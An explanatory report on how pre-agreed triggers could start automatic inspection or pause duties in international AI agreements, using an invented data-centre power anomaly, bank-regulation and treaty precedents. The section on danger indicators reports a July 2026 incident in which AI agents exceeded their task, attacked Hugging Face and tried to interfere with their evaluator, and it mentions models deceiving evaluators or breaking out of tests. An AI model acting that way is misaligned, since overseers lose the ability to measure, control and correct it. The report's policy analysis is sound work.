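# Pre-agreed triggers and automatic obligations in agreements on AI development

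## Why disputes over compliance are slow, and what a trigger changes

A trigger in an international agreement is an event, specified beforehand, that starts a duty without anyone first having to show that a state broke the rules. In an agreement on the development of artificial intelligence (AI), the event might be an unexplained reading at a data centre, and the state responsible might then have to admit inspectors, hand over records or pause the work for a time. No AI agreement with such clauses appears to be in force, but researchers have worked out a good deal about how states could check compliance with one, and arms control, finance and public health offer precedents for duties that start automatically. The main argument for triggers is speed, because a dispute over whether an odd reading proves cheating can outlast the activity that caused the reading.

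### An unexplained 28 megawatts

Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed to declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP before it starts. A training run is the computation that sets or changes an AI model's internal parameters, and its size is the number of floating-point arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. The agreement sets up a technical monitoring body that meters electricity use at the large data centres in both countries and passes the results to both governments.

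One of these data centres, in state A, has a capacity of 50,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, or about 990 trillion half-precision operations a second. With its share of servers and cooling, each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts when busy, so the site would draw 70 megawatts at full load. State A has declared that the site only answers customers' queries to existing models, work that should take about 35 megawatts. The meters show 63. (The states, the site and these figures are invented.)

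At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, the missing 28 megawatts would feed 20,000 chips. Developers already commonly reach about half of a chip's theoretical maximum in training, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not gone through formal peer review. At that rate the 20,000 chips would perform

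20,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 ≈ 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

and would pass the 10²⁵ limit in just under twelve days. Idle chips draw some power too, so the same gap could hide more than 20,000 working chips and a faster run.

State B's analysts suspect an undeclared training run, and they may be right. But Baker and colleagues describe several ways an honest operator can look like a dishonest one. The operator may run its chips less efficiently than the monitoring body assumed, or accept lower throughput so that customers get their answers sooner. It may be running something other than AI on the same hardware, such as a scientific simulation. A miscalibrated meter would also produce a mismatch. At this point all anyone has is an anomaly, meaning a monitoring result that does not match what a party declared or what permitted activity would produce, and that may have an innocent cause.

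### From the reading to a verdict

Six stages lie between the reading and a verdict: detection, interpretation, accusation, decision, access and finding.

Detection is a technical task, and in this case a cheap one. Baker and colleagues point out that a few standard electricity meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre's power use. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and the meters would need tamper-evident packaging.

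Interpretation is also technical, and much harder. To judge whether 35 megawatts is the right figure for the declared work, the monitoring body has to run similar work on similar hardware or rely on a model of that work, which A may have supplied. Whole-site metering adds error, because someone has to estimate the power drawn by the cooling plant and the ordinary processors and subtract it. If state A is cheating, it will also try to make a training run look like something else. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that using power readings alone to tell workloads apart is likely to be difficult against a well-resourced state. They think it might become feasible if the verifier got temporary access to the code, which would supply correctly labelled examples, but A controls the code.

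An accusation makes the dispute political. State B has to decide whether to tell A, and perhaps the world, that it suspects a breach. If B is wrong, it loses credibility and sours relations. If B has its own intelligence to back up the meters, making the case may expose the source. B therefore has reasons to wait for another month of readings. When B does accuse A, A can reply that demand for its AI services has risen, and no one outside the site can check.

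The decision on what to do next is also political, and its speed depends heavily on who has to agree. Usually, technical staff check compliance and diplomats decide how to respond. In nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does the checking and, as Baker and colleagues describe it, mostly refers apparent breaches to states for enforcement, chiefly through a report to the UN Security Council.

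Inspectors do technical work once they are inside a site, but the states first bargain over what the inspectors may see. Even if State A is innocent, it has good reason to bargain, since the site may hold model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), algorithms and customers' data. Managed access, which is inspection under agreed limits such as shrouded equipment, exists to protect secrets like these that are unrelated to compliance. If the parties have not written those limits down beforehand, they must negotiate them after one has accused the other.

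The last stage is the finding of violation, a formal decision by a state or a treaty body that a party has broken the agreement. States base this decision on technical evidence, but they also consider their alliances and trade.

These stages form a loop. The analysts cannot interpret the reading without access to the site, State B cannot easily get access without making an accusation, and it does not want to accuse State A based on a reading it cannot interpret. State A can let this continue for a long time without telling a provable lie, while an undeclared run takes twelve days.

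### What monitoring can settle from outside

Monitoring that showed directly what the chips were doing would end arguments over megawatts, but it would not necessarily remove the difficulty. How much there is to monitor depends on what the agreement limits. Baker and colleagues list rules that states might want: regular tests of frontier models for risks to international security, safeguards in development and deployment, a halt on any model whose risks are unmanageable, public disclosure of models and their training compute, shared access to models, and limits on military models. They consider only work that uses thousands of high-end chips over several months, because smaller activity would be hard to separate from statistical noise and monitoring it would require intrusion into ordinary computing. Within that scope, most of the rules require a verifier to establish what models, data and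 code the chips processed. The verifier must check that declared work is what the state claims, and that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centres. The 28 megawatts raise the question of undeclared work at a known site.

All of this requires a register of chips. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites and only a few firms make advanced chips. Inspectors could start now by counting chips and installing cameras. Chips could also prove their own location by how quickly they respond to servers around the world, but they would first need better protection against tampering. A register of declared chips on Chinese soil would still miss smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China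 would get nearly a third of its advanced compute from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027 and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, though the United States tightened its rules on both routes in November 2026.

The monitoring body would learn more from network readings than from power readings. One proposal is a tap, a device vetted by both sides that intercepts the data passing between chips so that a verifier can compare it with the declared work. Another, which Scher and Thiergart find especially promising, is to limit the traffic. Groups of, say, 128 chips keep fast links to one another but get only a slow link to the outside, which is enough to carry answers to customers but far too slow for the constant exchange of updates that large training runs need. If state A's site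 had been under such a cap, the 28 stray megawatts would have been much less alarming.

Workload logs come closest to a direct answer. The site records what its chips did, the verifier checks the record, and the state then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. In the invented case, the declared work would keep 25,000 chips busy, but the power use implies 45,000, which leaves 480,000 chip-hours a day to explain. To check that the logs are accurate, the verifier can re-run a sample of the logged work and compare the results. It has to do this in a data centre that both states trust not to leak the model or the data, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to arrange.

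Satellite images can help locate a data centre, but knowing what it does is much harder, and Baker and colleagues count the images among the less robust supplements. They rate reports from staff more highly. A large AI project involves hundreds of employees, any of whom might notice a false declaration. Since a state may watch its staff and read their messages, they suggest that the agreement require each state to send relevant employees on routine visits of equal length to a building the verifier controls, so that a whistleblower does not stand out. Rewards would help but would also tempt people to invent allegations, which is a reason to pay only when someone independent confirms the report. It is unclear whether these measures would work against a state that divides the work into compartments and picks loyal staff.

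Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research makes substantial progress, while whistleblower programmes and interviews need relatively little preparation. Scher and Thiergart say most of the methods they survey are years of research away, but that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. In the near term, then, resolving an anomaly at state A's data centre means inspecting the site or getting the logs, and the dispute is stuck at that step.

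### The same case with a trigger

The agreement between A and B could include one more clause. If, for seven consecutive days, a site's metered power draw stays more than 20 per cent above what its declared work explains, the state must give the site's workload logs to the monitoring body. If the logs do not explain the gap, the state must admit inspectors.

Crossing that line is the trigger. A trigger is an anomaly or event, specified in the agreement, that starts a stated obligation when it occurs. Many things besides power could serve as triggers. A's resulting duty is an automatic obligation, meaning that it begins without a vote or a judgement that anyone broke the agreement. With 35 megawatts explained, the line is at 42 megawatts, and the site draws far more. After seven days, a hidden run on 20,000 chips would have completed about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 60 per cent of the limit, so the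 duty would start four or five days before the run became a violation. It is uncertain whether inspectors could arrive and understand what they saw in that time.

| Stage | Character | Without a trigger | With a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Technical | Meters record 63 megawatts against an expected 35 | The same |
| Interpretation | Technical | Analysts work from outside the site | Staff compare the reading with a line in the text, then study A's logs |
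| Accusation | Political | B weighs whether to voice its suspicion | Nobody has to accuse anyone |
| Decision | Political | The parties argue over whether to demand access | The parties decided when they signed |
| Access | Both | A and B bargain over terms | The terms stand in the agreement |
| Finding | Political, on technical evidence | Rests largely on the reading | Rests on logs and inspection, if the case gets that far |

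The loop breaks because the reading itself now triggers access. State B does not have to stake its credibility, and state A can open its logs without conceding anything, just as a driver who stops at a routine checkpoint admits no offence. If the logs show a service that trades throughput for speed, the matter ends without a finding of violation. If they show a training run, the states still have to decide politically what A did and what should follow, but they have evidence to work from.

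A trigger also changes what a refusal means. Without the clause, A can turn inspectors away and say that B is only looking for secrets. With it, the question is whether A handed over the logs, which outsiders can judge without knowing anything about chips. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation practice lets verifiers presume a violation when a state does not cooperate, and that an AI agreement could define non-cooperation itself as a procedural breach.

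The parties will still argue under a trigger, but much of the argument moves to the negotiations, where they have to agree on how to calculate the power draw that declared work explains. Baker and colleagues list that kind of modelling among the open research problems. If the text leaves the method vague, A will dispute the 35 megawatts instead of the 28. A cheat can also work out from a fixed line how much undeclared power it can safely use. Twenty per cent of 35 megawatts is 7, enough for 5,000 chips, which on the same assumptions would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 47 days without crossing the line. A lower line would catch them but would also send inspectors to more innocent sites.

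### What governments and companies had agreed by December 2026

Nothing that governments or AI companies had announced by early December 2026 appears to contain a clause like this, or any means of verification between states.

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) on 29 September. The one-page accord is voluntary, and President Trump described the approach as self-policing, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised layers of controls and audits, including monitoring of models during training and deployment and an internal team that checks the monitoring and fixes faults. On 3 December, they agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31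 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that January date. If one of these controls detected a model accessing systems without authorization, the company would apparently decide for itself what to do next. No published term seems to attach a fixed duty to such an event or let another state inspect the records.

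The United States and China have discussed AI more than they have put agreements in writing. They held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the talks resumed, called that affirmation the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries and noted that the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

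In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, with its next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Analysts in War on the Rocks (2026) noted that neither has an enforcement or verification mechanism. They classed both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to try to avoid misunderstandings, like the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. Such measures are easy to abandon. In 2023, for example, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency.

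The November exchange added little that anyone could check. A week beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and set up the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Press accounts describe only the leaders' meeting, so it is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the Dialogue. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but the written statements did not include this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gave a more general account from the Chinese state agency Xinhua,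 in which Xi told Trump that they should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, their timing or how the two countries would apply them. He has meanwhile declared that the United States opposes any global regulation of AI.

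A trade dispute the same month is a small example of a compliance dispute without a trigger. Within days of Washington imposing its new chip rules, China's Commerce Ministry said they violated understandings between the two leaders and warned of unspecified countermeasures, The Straits Times reported.

The incident channel is the nearest thing to a starting point for a trigger. Under the September arrangement, state B could use it to ask about the 28 megawatts, but nothing made public would oblige state A to answer. President Obama used the Moscow line similarly in 2016, to warn President Putin about election interference. To make the channel part of a trigger, the two governments would have to settle which incidents count and what each side must then tell the other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found both points unclear when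 the governments announced the channel.

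## What can serve as a trigger

States A and B chose power draw, but an agreement could name many other events, such as a chip missing from its rack, a camera that goes offline, or an AI model that starts to do its developer's research. An event makes a usable trigger if someone can measure it, both governments interpret the measurement the same way, a cheating state would find it hard to avoid, and it seldom happens while everyone is complying. The last condition matters because every false alarm subjects a compliant state to an inspection or a delay.

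The clause on power passes the first test easily. It passes the other three only in part, because A and B can dispute how much of the power use the declared work accounts for, a party that cheats slowly can stay below the threshold, and an inefficient operator can exceed it in good faith.

Possible triggers are of three kinds. Compliance anomalies are readings that conflict with what a party declared, such as unexplained power draw, chips missing from a register, or logged computations that give different results when re-run. Monitoring failures include broken seals and lost data feeds. Danger indicators are signs that AI is becoming more hazardous or harder to control, regardless of who is developing it or whether the development is lawful.

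### Compliance anomalies

The verifier checks workload logs, for example, by re-running a sample of the workloads. If a result differs from the one the developer saved, the log may be false, or the arithmetic may have drifted, because chips round their sums and can add the same numbers in a different order each time. Baker and colleagues treat this drift as a separate technical problem for verifiers who want to reproduce a model's answers. The agreement therefore has to state how far two results may differ before the re-run counts as failed.

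A re-run cannot catch work that nobody logged. That work should show up instead as chip-hours that the logs leave unexplained.

A could still pad its log by recording a real, reproducible job and claiming that it took far more chip time than it did. Catching this requires modelling expected power, an unsolved problem that the trigger itself also depends on. Baker and colleagues also list as unsolved the detection of code and data that a developer has designed to fool a partial re-run.

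Missing chips are easier to agree on, because two inspectors who count the chips at a declared site should get the same number. If chips reported their own location, the count could be continuous, but Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts a chip's private key can fake its location. Operators also scrap chips that burn out, so an agreement could require them to keep the dead chips for inspectors to count.

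### Monitoring failures

A broken seal can serve as a trigger because both sides can see whether a seal is intact. Several of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe need sealed equipment, including network taps and tamper-proof enclosures around servers. If someone opens an enclosure, the verifier can no longer vouch for the data since the last check, but the opening is not evidence of what state A did during that time.

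A competent cheat would try to compromise the device before installation, or copy its key and send plausible readings, so the seal would stay intact and the feed would never drop. Baker and colleagues name untrusted suppliers as a severe security problem for chips with built-in monitoring, and they list suitable tamper-proof enclosures among the things engineers still have to develop. Until then, a trigger on broken seals will mostly detect careless cheating and accidental damage by technicians or the weather.

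A clause triggered by missing meter data is simpler if it imposes the same duty whatever the cause. After a set number of hours without data from its site, A must repair the line that carries the readings, hand over any stored readings and let a technician check the seals. If the clause excuses storms, A and B will argue about whether a storm caused the outage.

How many hours to allow depends on how much training a party could hide during a monitoring outage. If A stopped serving customers and put all 50,000 chips on one training run, at half their theoretical maximum, the chips would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and reach the 10²⁵ limit in under five days. A one-day outage could therefore hide about a fifth of the run. A 24-hour trigger looks reasonable on those numbers, provided that the agreement also caps total outage time over a period such as a quarter. Without the cap, A could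 complete the whole run during five separate one-day outages.

Better hardware would remove most of the difficulty. A sealed meter with a battery and its own memory would keep recording through the storm and send the stored data afterwards. The trigger could then be missing data instead of a lost connection, so storms would rarely set it off.

### Danger indicators

Some proposals would have governments act on what AI systems can do or are starting to do. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that the two governments should stop trying to negotiate how fast AI moves and "negotiate when to brake". Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks that waiting until a model can copy itself or evade control may be too late. She wants agreement beforehand on early warnings:

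- rapid growth in how much AI research AI systems do on their own;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations;
- sharp movement towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities;
- unusual increases in computing use;
- development practices that leave people less able to see what the systems are doing.

When the agreed indicators show a dangerous capability approaching faster than safeguards can keep up, specified development steps would slow or stop.

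None of these events need involve cheating. State A could declare every training run, keep every chip on the register, and still find that its models had taken over half of its researchers' work within a year. Inspectors at its data centres would find no violation, but both A and B would be in danger. A could also hide an illegal run that produced a mediocre model and changed no danger indicator. Since the indicator is evidence of risk, the duty it triggers ought to address that risk through slower development, stronger safeguards and more testing, rather than through an inspection to find out whether A lied.

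The families can overlap, as they do for computing use. If A declares the unexplained 28 megawatts as a new training run within the limit, the compliance anomaly disappears, but the jump in computing might still count as a warning on Wagman's list.

AI companies were already using danger indicators in what the field calls if-then commitments. Under these commitments, as a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer describes them, a developer whose model has capability X must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if they are not ready. The primer calls X a tripwire. Its example is a model that could coach a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could then deploy the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and store it only where terrorists would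 be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could do neither should not even keep the model.

According to the primer, people who expect a capability next year and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same commitment, because the sceptics believe it will require little more of them than some testing. This argument also applies well to rival governments.

Nobody can run the ideal test of that tripwire, in which novices would try to build the weapon with the model's help. Developers could approximate it in a laboratory with a harmless stand-in, but that is slow and expensive, so in 2024 most tests asked models questions about biology and chemistry. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites the researcher Luca Righetti's objection that a model that fails such tests is probably safe in that respect, but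 one that passes may still be no use to a bioterrorist. Used as triggers, these tests would therefore go off too often. Righetti suggests starting from an experiment that would persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and working back to something practical.

The Carnegie primer proposes that the "then" start when tests show the capability is near, accepting early alarms in exchange for a buffer. A group of Chinese and Western AI scientists asked for much the same thing in a statement that Gardels prints in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They called for early-warning thresholds set below agreed red lines. Models under the thresholds would get light testing, and developers of models above them would have to document a case for safety.

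A developer that does its own measuring can easily evade a danger indicator. It can decline to test, or it can test halfheartedly, since a model may show an ability only under the right prompt or with the right tools. Wagman's example of manipulated evaluations is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their task, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. The incident was a clear warning about the agents, but not evidence of whether a government was keeping its promises. The manipulation was also crude enough to notice, whereas a model that was very good at deceiving evaluators might never set off a trigger that depends on catching it.

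The Chinese and US governments do not yet interpret such signs the same way, though they worry about some of the same ones. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework names models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Shortly before the September 2026 talks, Chinese state television called for distinguishing a genuine security threat from mere technological competition. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed adopting the phrase "genuine security threat" and defining, narrowly at first, which threats would oblige both sides to slow down. It conceded that there will always be ways to refuse to agree on a definition. Companies also lack a common benchmark,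 although nine of the twelve leading developers had set thresholds for extra caution, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

### Staying under the line

A cheat can hide 5,000 chips, drawing 7 megawatts, under the 20 per cent line for the 47 days that a forbidden run would take. To catch this, the agreement could add a second trigger based on energy, for any site whose unexplained use passes 4,000 megawatt-hours within 90 days. On the assumptions used for A's site, a 10²⁵ run needs about 5.6 million chip-hours, which use 7,900 megawatt-hours, at any speed. Unexplained power use of 28 megawatts would reach the trigger in six days, and 7 megawatts would reach it in 24, about halfway through the run in either case.

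The drawback is that if the agreed model of A's declared work is wrong by just 2 megawatts, an honest site will pass 4,000 megawatt-hours before the 90 days are up. A cheat that keeps its hidden draw below about 1.85 megawatts still avoids the trigger, but its run would take about six months instead of 47 days, which is a real gain for state B.

If the limit applies to each training run, a developer can also get around it by splitting the work. A company in state A could do one run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, save the model, and start a second run of the same size from where the first one stopped. Each run is legal, but the finished model has had 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training. The remedy is to count all the computation that went into the model, including what went into any model it started from. The EU's AI Act does the first part of this by counting the cumulative computation used for a model's training.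 The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also cover smaller models made from larger ones by distillation (training a small model on a large one's outputs) or quantisation (storing a model's numbers less precisely). According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the computation behind the larger model counts when deciding whether the smaller one is "general-purpose" at all.

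A counting rule helps only if the verifier knows which earlier model, if any, a new model was trained from. A could falsely claim that its second run started from scratch. Re-running the opening steps of that run might expose the lie, since a half-trained model should perform far better at the start than an untrained one.

Splitting a training run across sites is harder to address. Scher and Thiergart warn that many groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could jointly carry out one large run, so an agreement that exempts small sites leaves an obvious way to cheat. They conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. For the same reason, the energy count would have to cover all of a state's sites together.

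A compute threshold can also go out of date without anyone cheating. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If a new method needed a tenth of the FLOP, state A could use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the limit, to train a model that used to take 9 × 10²⁵, and its meters and logs would show no violation.

Most proposals would have the parties revise the limit over time. Scholefield and colleagues report that Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want treaty members to meet at least once a year to revise it, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revisions may have to come every couple of months. Governments seldom renegotiate agreements that quickly. They could instead write a schedule into the original text that lowers the limit each year unless the parties agree to keep it unchanged.

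But a lower limit also leaves less time to notice a breach. Scholefield and colleagues collect thresholds that Miotti and Wasil, Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI have suggested for international agreements. Most are lower than those in domestic law. The right-hand column shows how long 20,000 hidden chips at A's site would need to reach each threshold.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Who proposed or adopted it | Time for 20,000 chips |
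|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²³ | Bilge | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and colleagues | 28 hours |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 12 days |
| 10²⁶ | President Biden's 2023 executive order | 117 days |

The seven-day power trigger works tolerably at a limit of 10²⁵ but is useless at 10²⁴, where it would go off almost six days after the violation. Most of these thresholds lead to oversight rather than a ban, but the delay is calculated the same way. At the lower limits, the agreement would have to rely on knowing about a run before it starts, or on physical restrictions such as caps on the links between chips.

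Some researchers doubt that compute is a good enough proxy for risk to serve as a trigger, because the link between a model's training compute and its abilities is an observed regularity, not a law of nature. The alternatives are also flawed, since nobody has an objective measure of training data quality and capabilities are hard to predict before training. Danger indicators are a natural complement to compliance triggers, because a capability test would still detect a dangerous model that a state had trained with little compute, while no compliance trigger would.

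### The bank ratios of 1991

American banking has used numerical triggers for decades, and the financial crisis of 2007 to 2010 tested them severely. Until 1991, supervisors had wide discretion over troubled banks and preferred to work with them informally. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, sampled 72 cases of banks struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Capital is, roughly, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. GAO reported in *Bank Supervision* (1991) that in about half of the cases, supervision neither raised the bank's capital nor fixed the problems reducing it. It judged that supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases, and recommended a system of tripwires tied to specific unsafe practices.

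Congress legislated the same year, but it tied the compulsory steps mainly to capital. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) sets out the scheme, known as prompt corrective action. Supervisors must class a bank as undercapitalised if its total capital falls below 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, and as significantly undercapitalised below 6 per cent. Falling short on any one of several capital ratios is enough. An undercapitalised bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital. Once its tangible equity, the most solid part of that capital, falls to 2 per cent of total assets, supervisors must generally close it within 90 days. Supervisors made little use of a separate provision on unsafe practices, which left more to their judgement.

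Bank capital ratios look like excellent triggers. Banks already report them, and all calculate them the same way. To avoid crossing the thresholds, banks also often hold more capital than the rules require. This is welcome because it makes them safer.

The crisis showed how late the ratios fell. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell below the capital thresholds and 270 of them failed, all at a loss to the deposit insurance fund. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, against 29.1 per cent for the 25 banks that failed without ever crossing a threshold. After controlling for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the triggers reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a statistically insignificant difference. Nearly half of the banks that failed had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less.

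Capital is a lagging measure because bad loans show up before they reduce it. By the third quarter of 2007, troubled loans made up 2.2 per cent of assets at the banks that later failed and 0.8 per cent at their healthier peers, and most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. The Federal Reserve OIG (2011), the central bank's inspector general, likewise concluded that regulators had applied the rules appropriately and attributed the weaknesses to the reliance on capital and the suddenness of the downturn.

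An event can pass all four tests (measurable, unambiguous, hard to dodge and rare among compliant parties) and still come after the damage. A count of FLOP has the same weakness as bank capital, since a run that crosses the limit has already broken the agreement. Power draw, chip movements and planned allocations of computing give earlier warning, but each is harder to interpret.

Supervisors' discretion did no better, however. Of 252 failed banks that GAO checked, supervisors had put 82.5 per cent on a watch list within the two years before failure, and the median bank on those lists had been there for 631 days. Yet in many cases supervisors took no enforcement action, or took it in the last days before failure. GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers based on earlier signs of trouble, and 23 of the 29 specialists it surveyed agreed that the scheme needed changing. GAO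 also warned that a lower threshold for action would catch more troubled banks but affect more healthy ones.

### A threshold that developers may rebut

The EU's AI Act tries to combine a number with a judgement. It places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it defines by their "high impact capabilities". Because that phrase is vague, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text as of July 2026, still has that figure. The Act also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

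According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that its model will meet it. The second deadline allows for an early warning, which the bank ratios did not. According to the passage of the Act's preamble in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers allocate computing for a large run well in advance, so they can know before training starts that a model will meet the condition. If a developer does not notify the Commission, the Commission may classify the model anyway once it finds out.

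The developer may attach "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Showing that safeguards have reduced the risk is not enough. Technology's Legal Edge describes the criteria as qualitative, with the burden of proof on the developer and broad discretion for the Commission. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the classification stands.

This division of labour resolves much of the old dispute between precise rules and broad standards. A precise rule is quick to apply and hard to dispute, but people can game it and it becomes outdated. A broad standard such as "genuine security threat" covers cases that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to decide what it means each time. In a treaty, that brings back the delay that triggers are meant to remove. Vague verbs cause the same problem. In the White House accord of September 2026, the companies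 declare that they "believe" each of them "should" put controls in place. They use "will" only where they promise to meet regularly. A former official of the US committee that vets foreign investments calls "believe" and "should" unfalsifiable in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, and says that any government lawyer would strike them from one of that committee's agreements.

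In the EU, crossing a numerical threshold triggers the duty, and it is then up to the developer to argue that the standard isn't met in its case. The same order would suit A and B. If A's power use passed a set level or some of its chips were missing, A would have to open its logs, and only then would anyone weigh its explanation. But the European Commission has the legal power to reject a developer's arguments, and nobody has that power over two rival states.

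## Who must act to start or stop the step

The agreement between A and B must settle in advance who has to act before A opens its logs, and who can prevent it. This decision rule sets who votes and how many votes start or stop a step. Rules that people call automatic can still require a lot of government action. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* (2026) describes UN sanctions on Iran as having returned automatically in September 2025. Before that, however, three governments had accused Iran of breaking its commitments, and the Security Council had failed to pass resolutions that would have kept the sanctions lifted.

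The rules differ mainly in what happens if governments do nothing, and the table compares four of them on that point. Snapback is the procedure in Security Council Resolution 2231 under which sanctions on Iran returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. In the last column, dozens of other states have joined A and B, and B wants inspectors at the site with the unexplained 28 megawatts.

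| Rule | Model | If nobody votes | Who could block access to A's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote starts the step | Nuclear test ban treaty: 30 of 51 Executive Council members | No inspection | As few as 20 members, by voting no or abstaining |
| A vote stops the step | Chemical Weapons Convention: three-quarters of a 41-member council | The inspection goes ahead | 31 members voting together |
| A political notice starts a clock that only a vote can stop | Snapback: 30 days | The step takes effect | Nobody, if B has a veto; otherwise nine of 15 Security Council members, if no permanent member objects |
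| A reading starts the step | The clause between A and B | The step starts | Nobody by voting, though A could refuse or dispute the calculation |

### Thirty votes to start an inspection

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and sensors around the world detect the seismic waves, sound and radioactive traces that an explosion produces. The sensors are very good. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) cites a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a state would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of conventional explosive to be 90 per cent sure of escaping the seismic stations.

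A detection does not oblige anyone to act. The treaty's data centre sends the readings to the member states, and each government decides whether the readings indicate a test and whether to ask for an inspection. The technical staff have less say in that judgement than their counterparts in nuclear safeguards or chemical weapons control.

Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), a state that requests an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour from the Executive Council. The request must rest on data from the sensors, on technical intelligence that states have gathered lawfully, or on both. Chalmers and Wingo note that some governments wanted to exclude intelligence. The suspected state has 72 hours to explain, and the Council must decide within 96 hours of the request. The requesting and suspected states may speak but not vote. Inspectors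 must arrive within six days of the request. If fewer than 30 members vote in favour, the staff stop their preparations and the process ends.

Because so much depended on the votes, governments understandably struggled to agree on who should have one. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group that followed the talks, listed the Council's composition among the hard political choices on which negotiators had made little progress.

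Suppose B files such a request after seven days of readings at A's site. The Council could decide as late as the eleventh day, and the inspectors could arrive as late as the thirteenth. A hidden run on 20,000 chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP before the end of the twelfth day. The inspectors might still find traces of the run, but they could not stop it. If A and B both sit on the Council, 49 members can vote, and A escapes inspection if 20 of them vote no, abstain or stay away, even if A has persuaded none of them that it is innocent.

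Nobody knows how governments would vote, because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by all 44 states that took part in the negotiations and had significant nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

### When silence lets the step go ahead

Under the test ban treaty, the Council must approve an inspection for it to start, but doesn't have to vote again for it to continue. The inspectors must send the Council a progress report within 25 days of the approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all 51 members votes within 72 hours to stop it.

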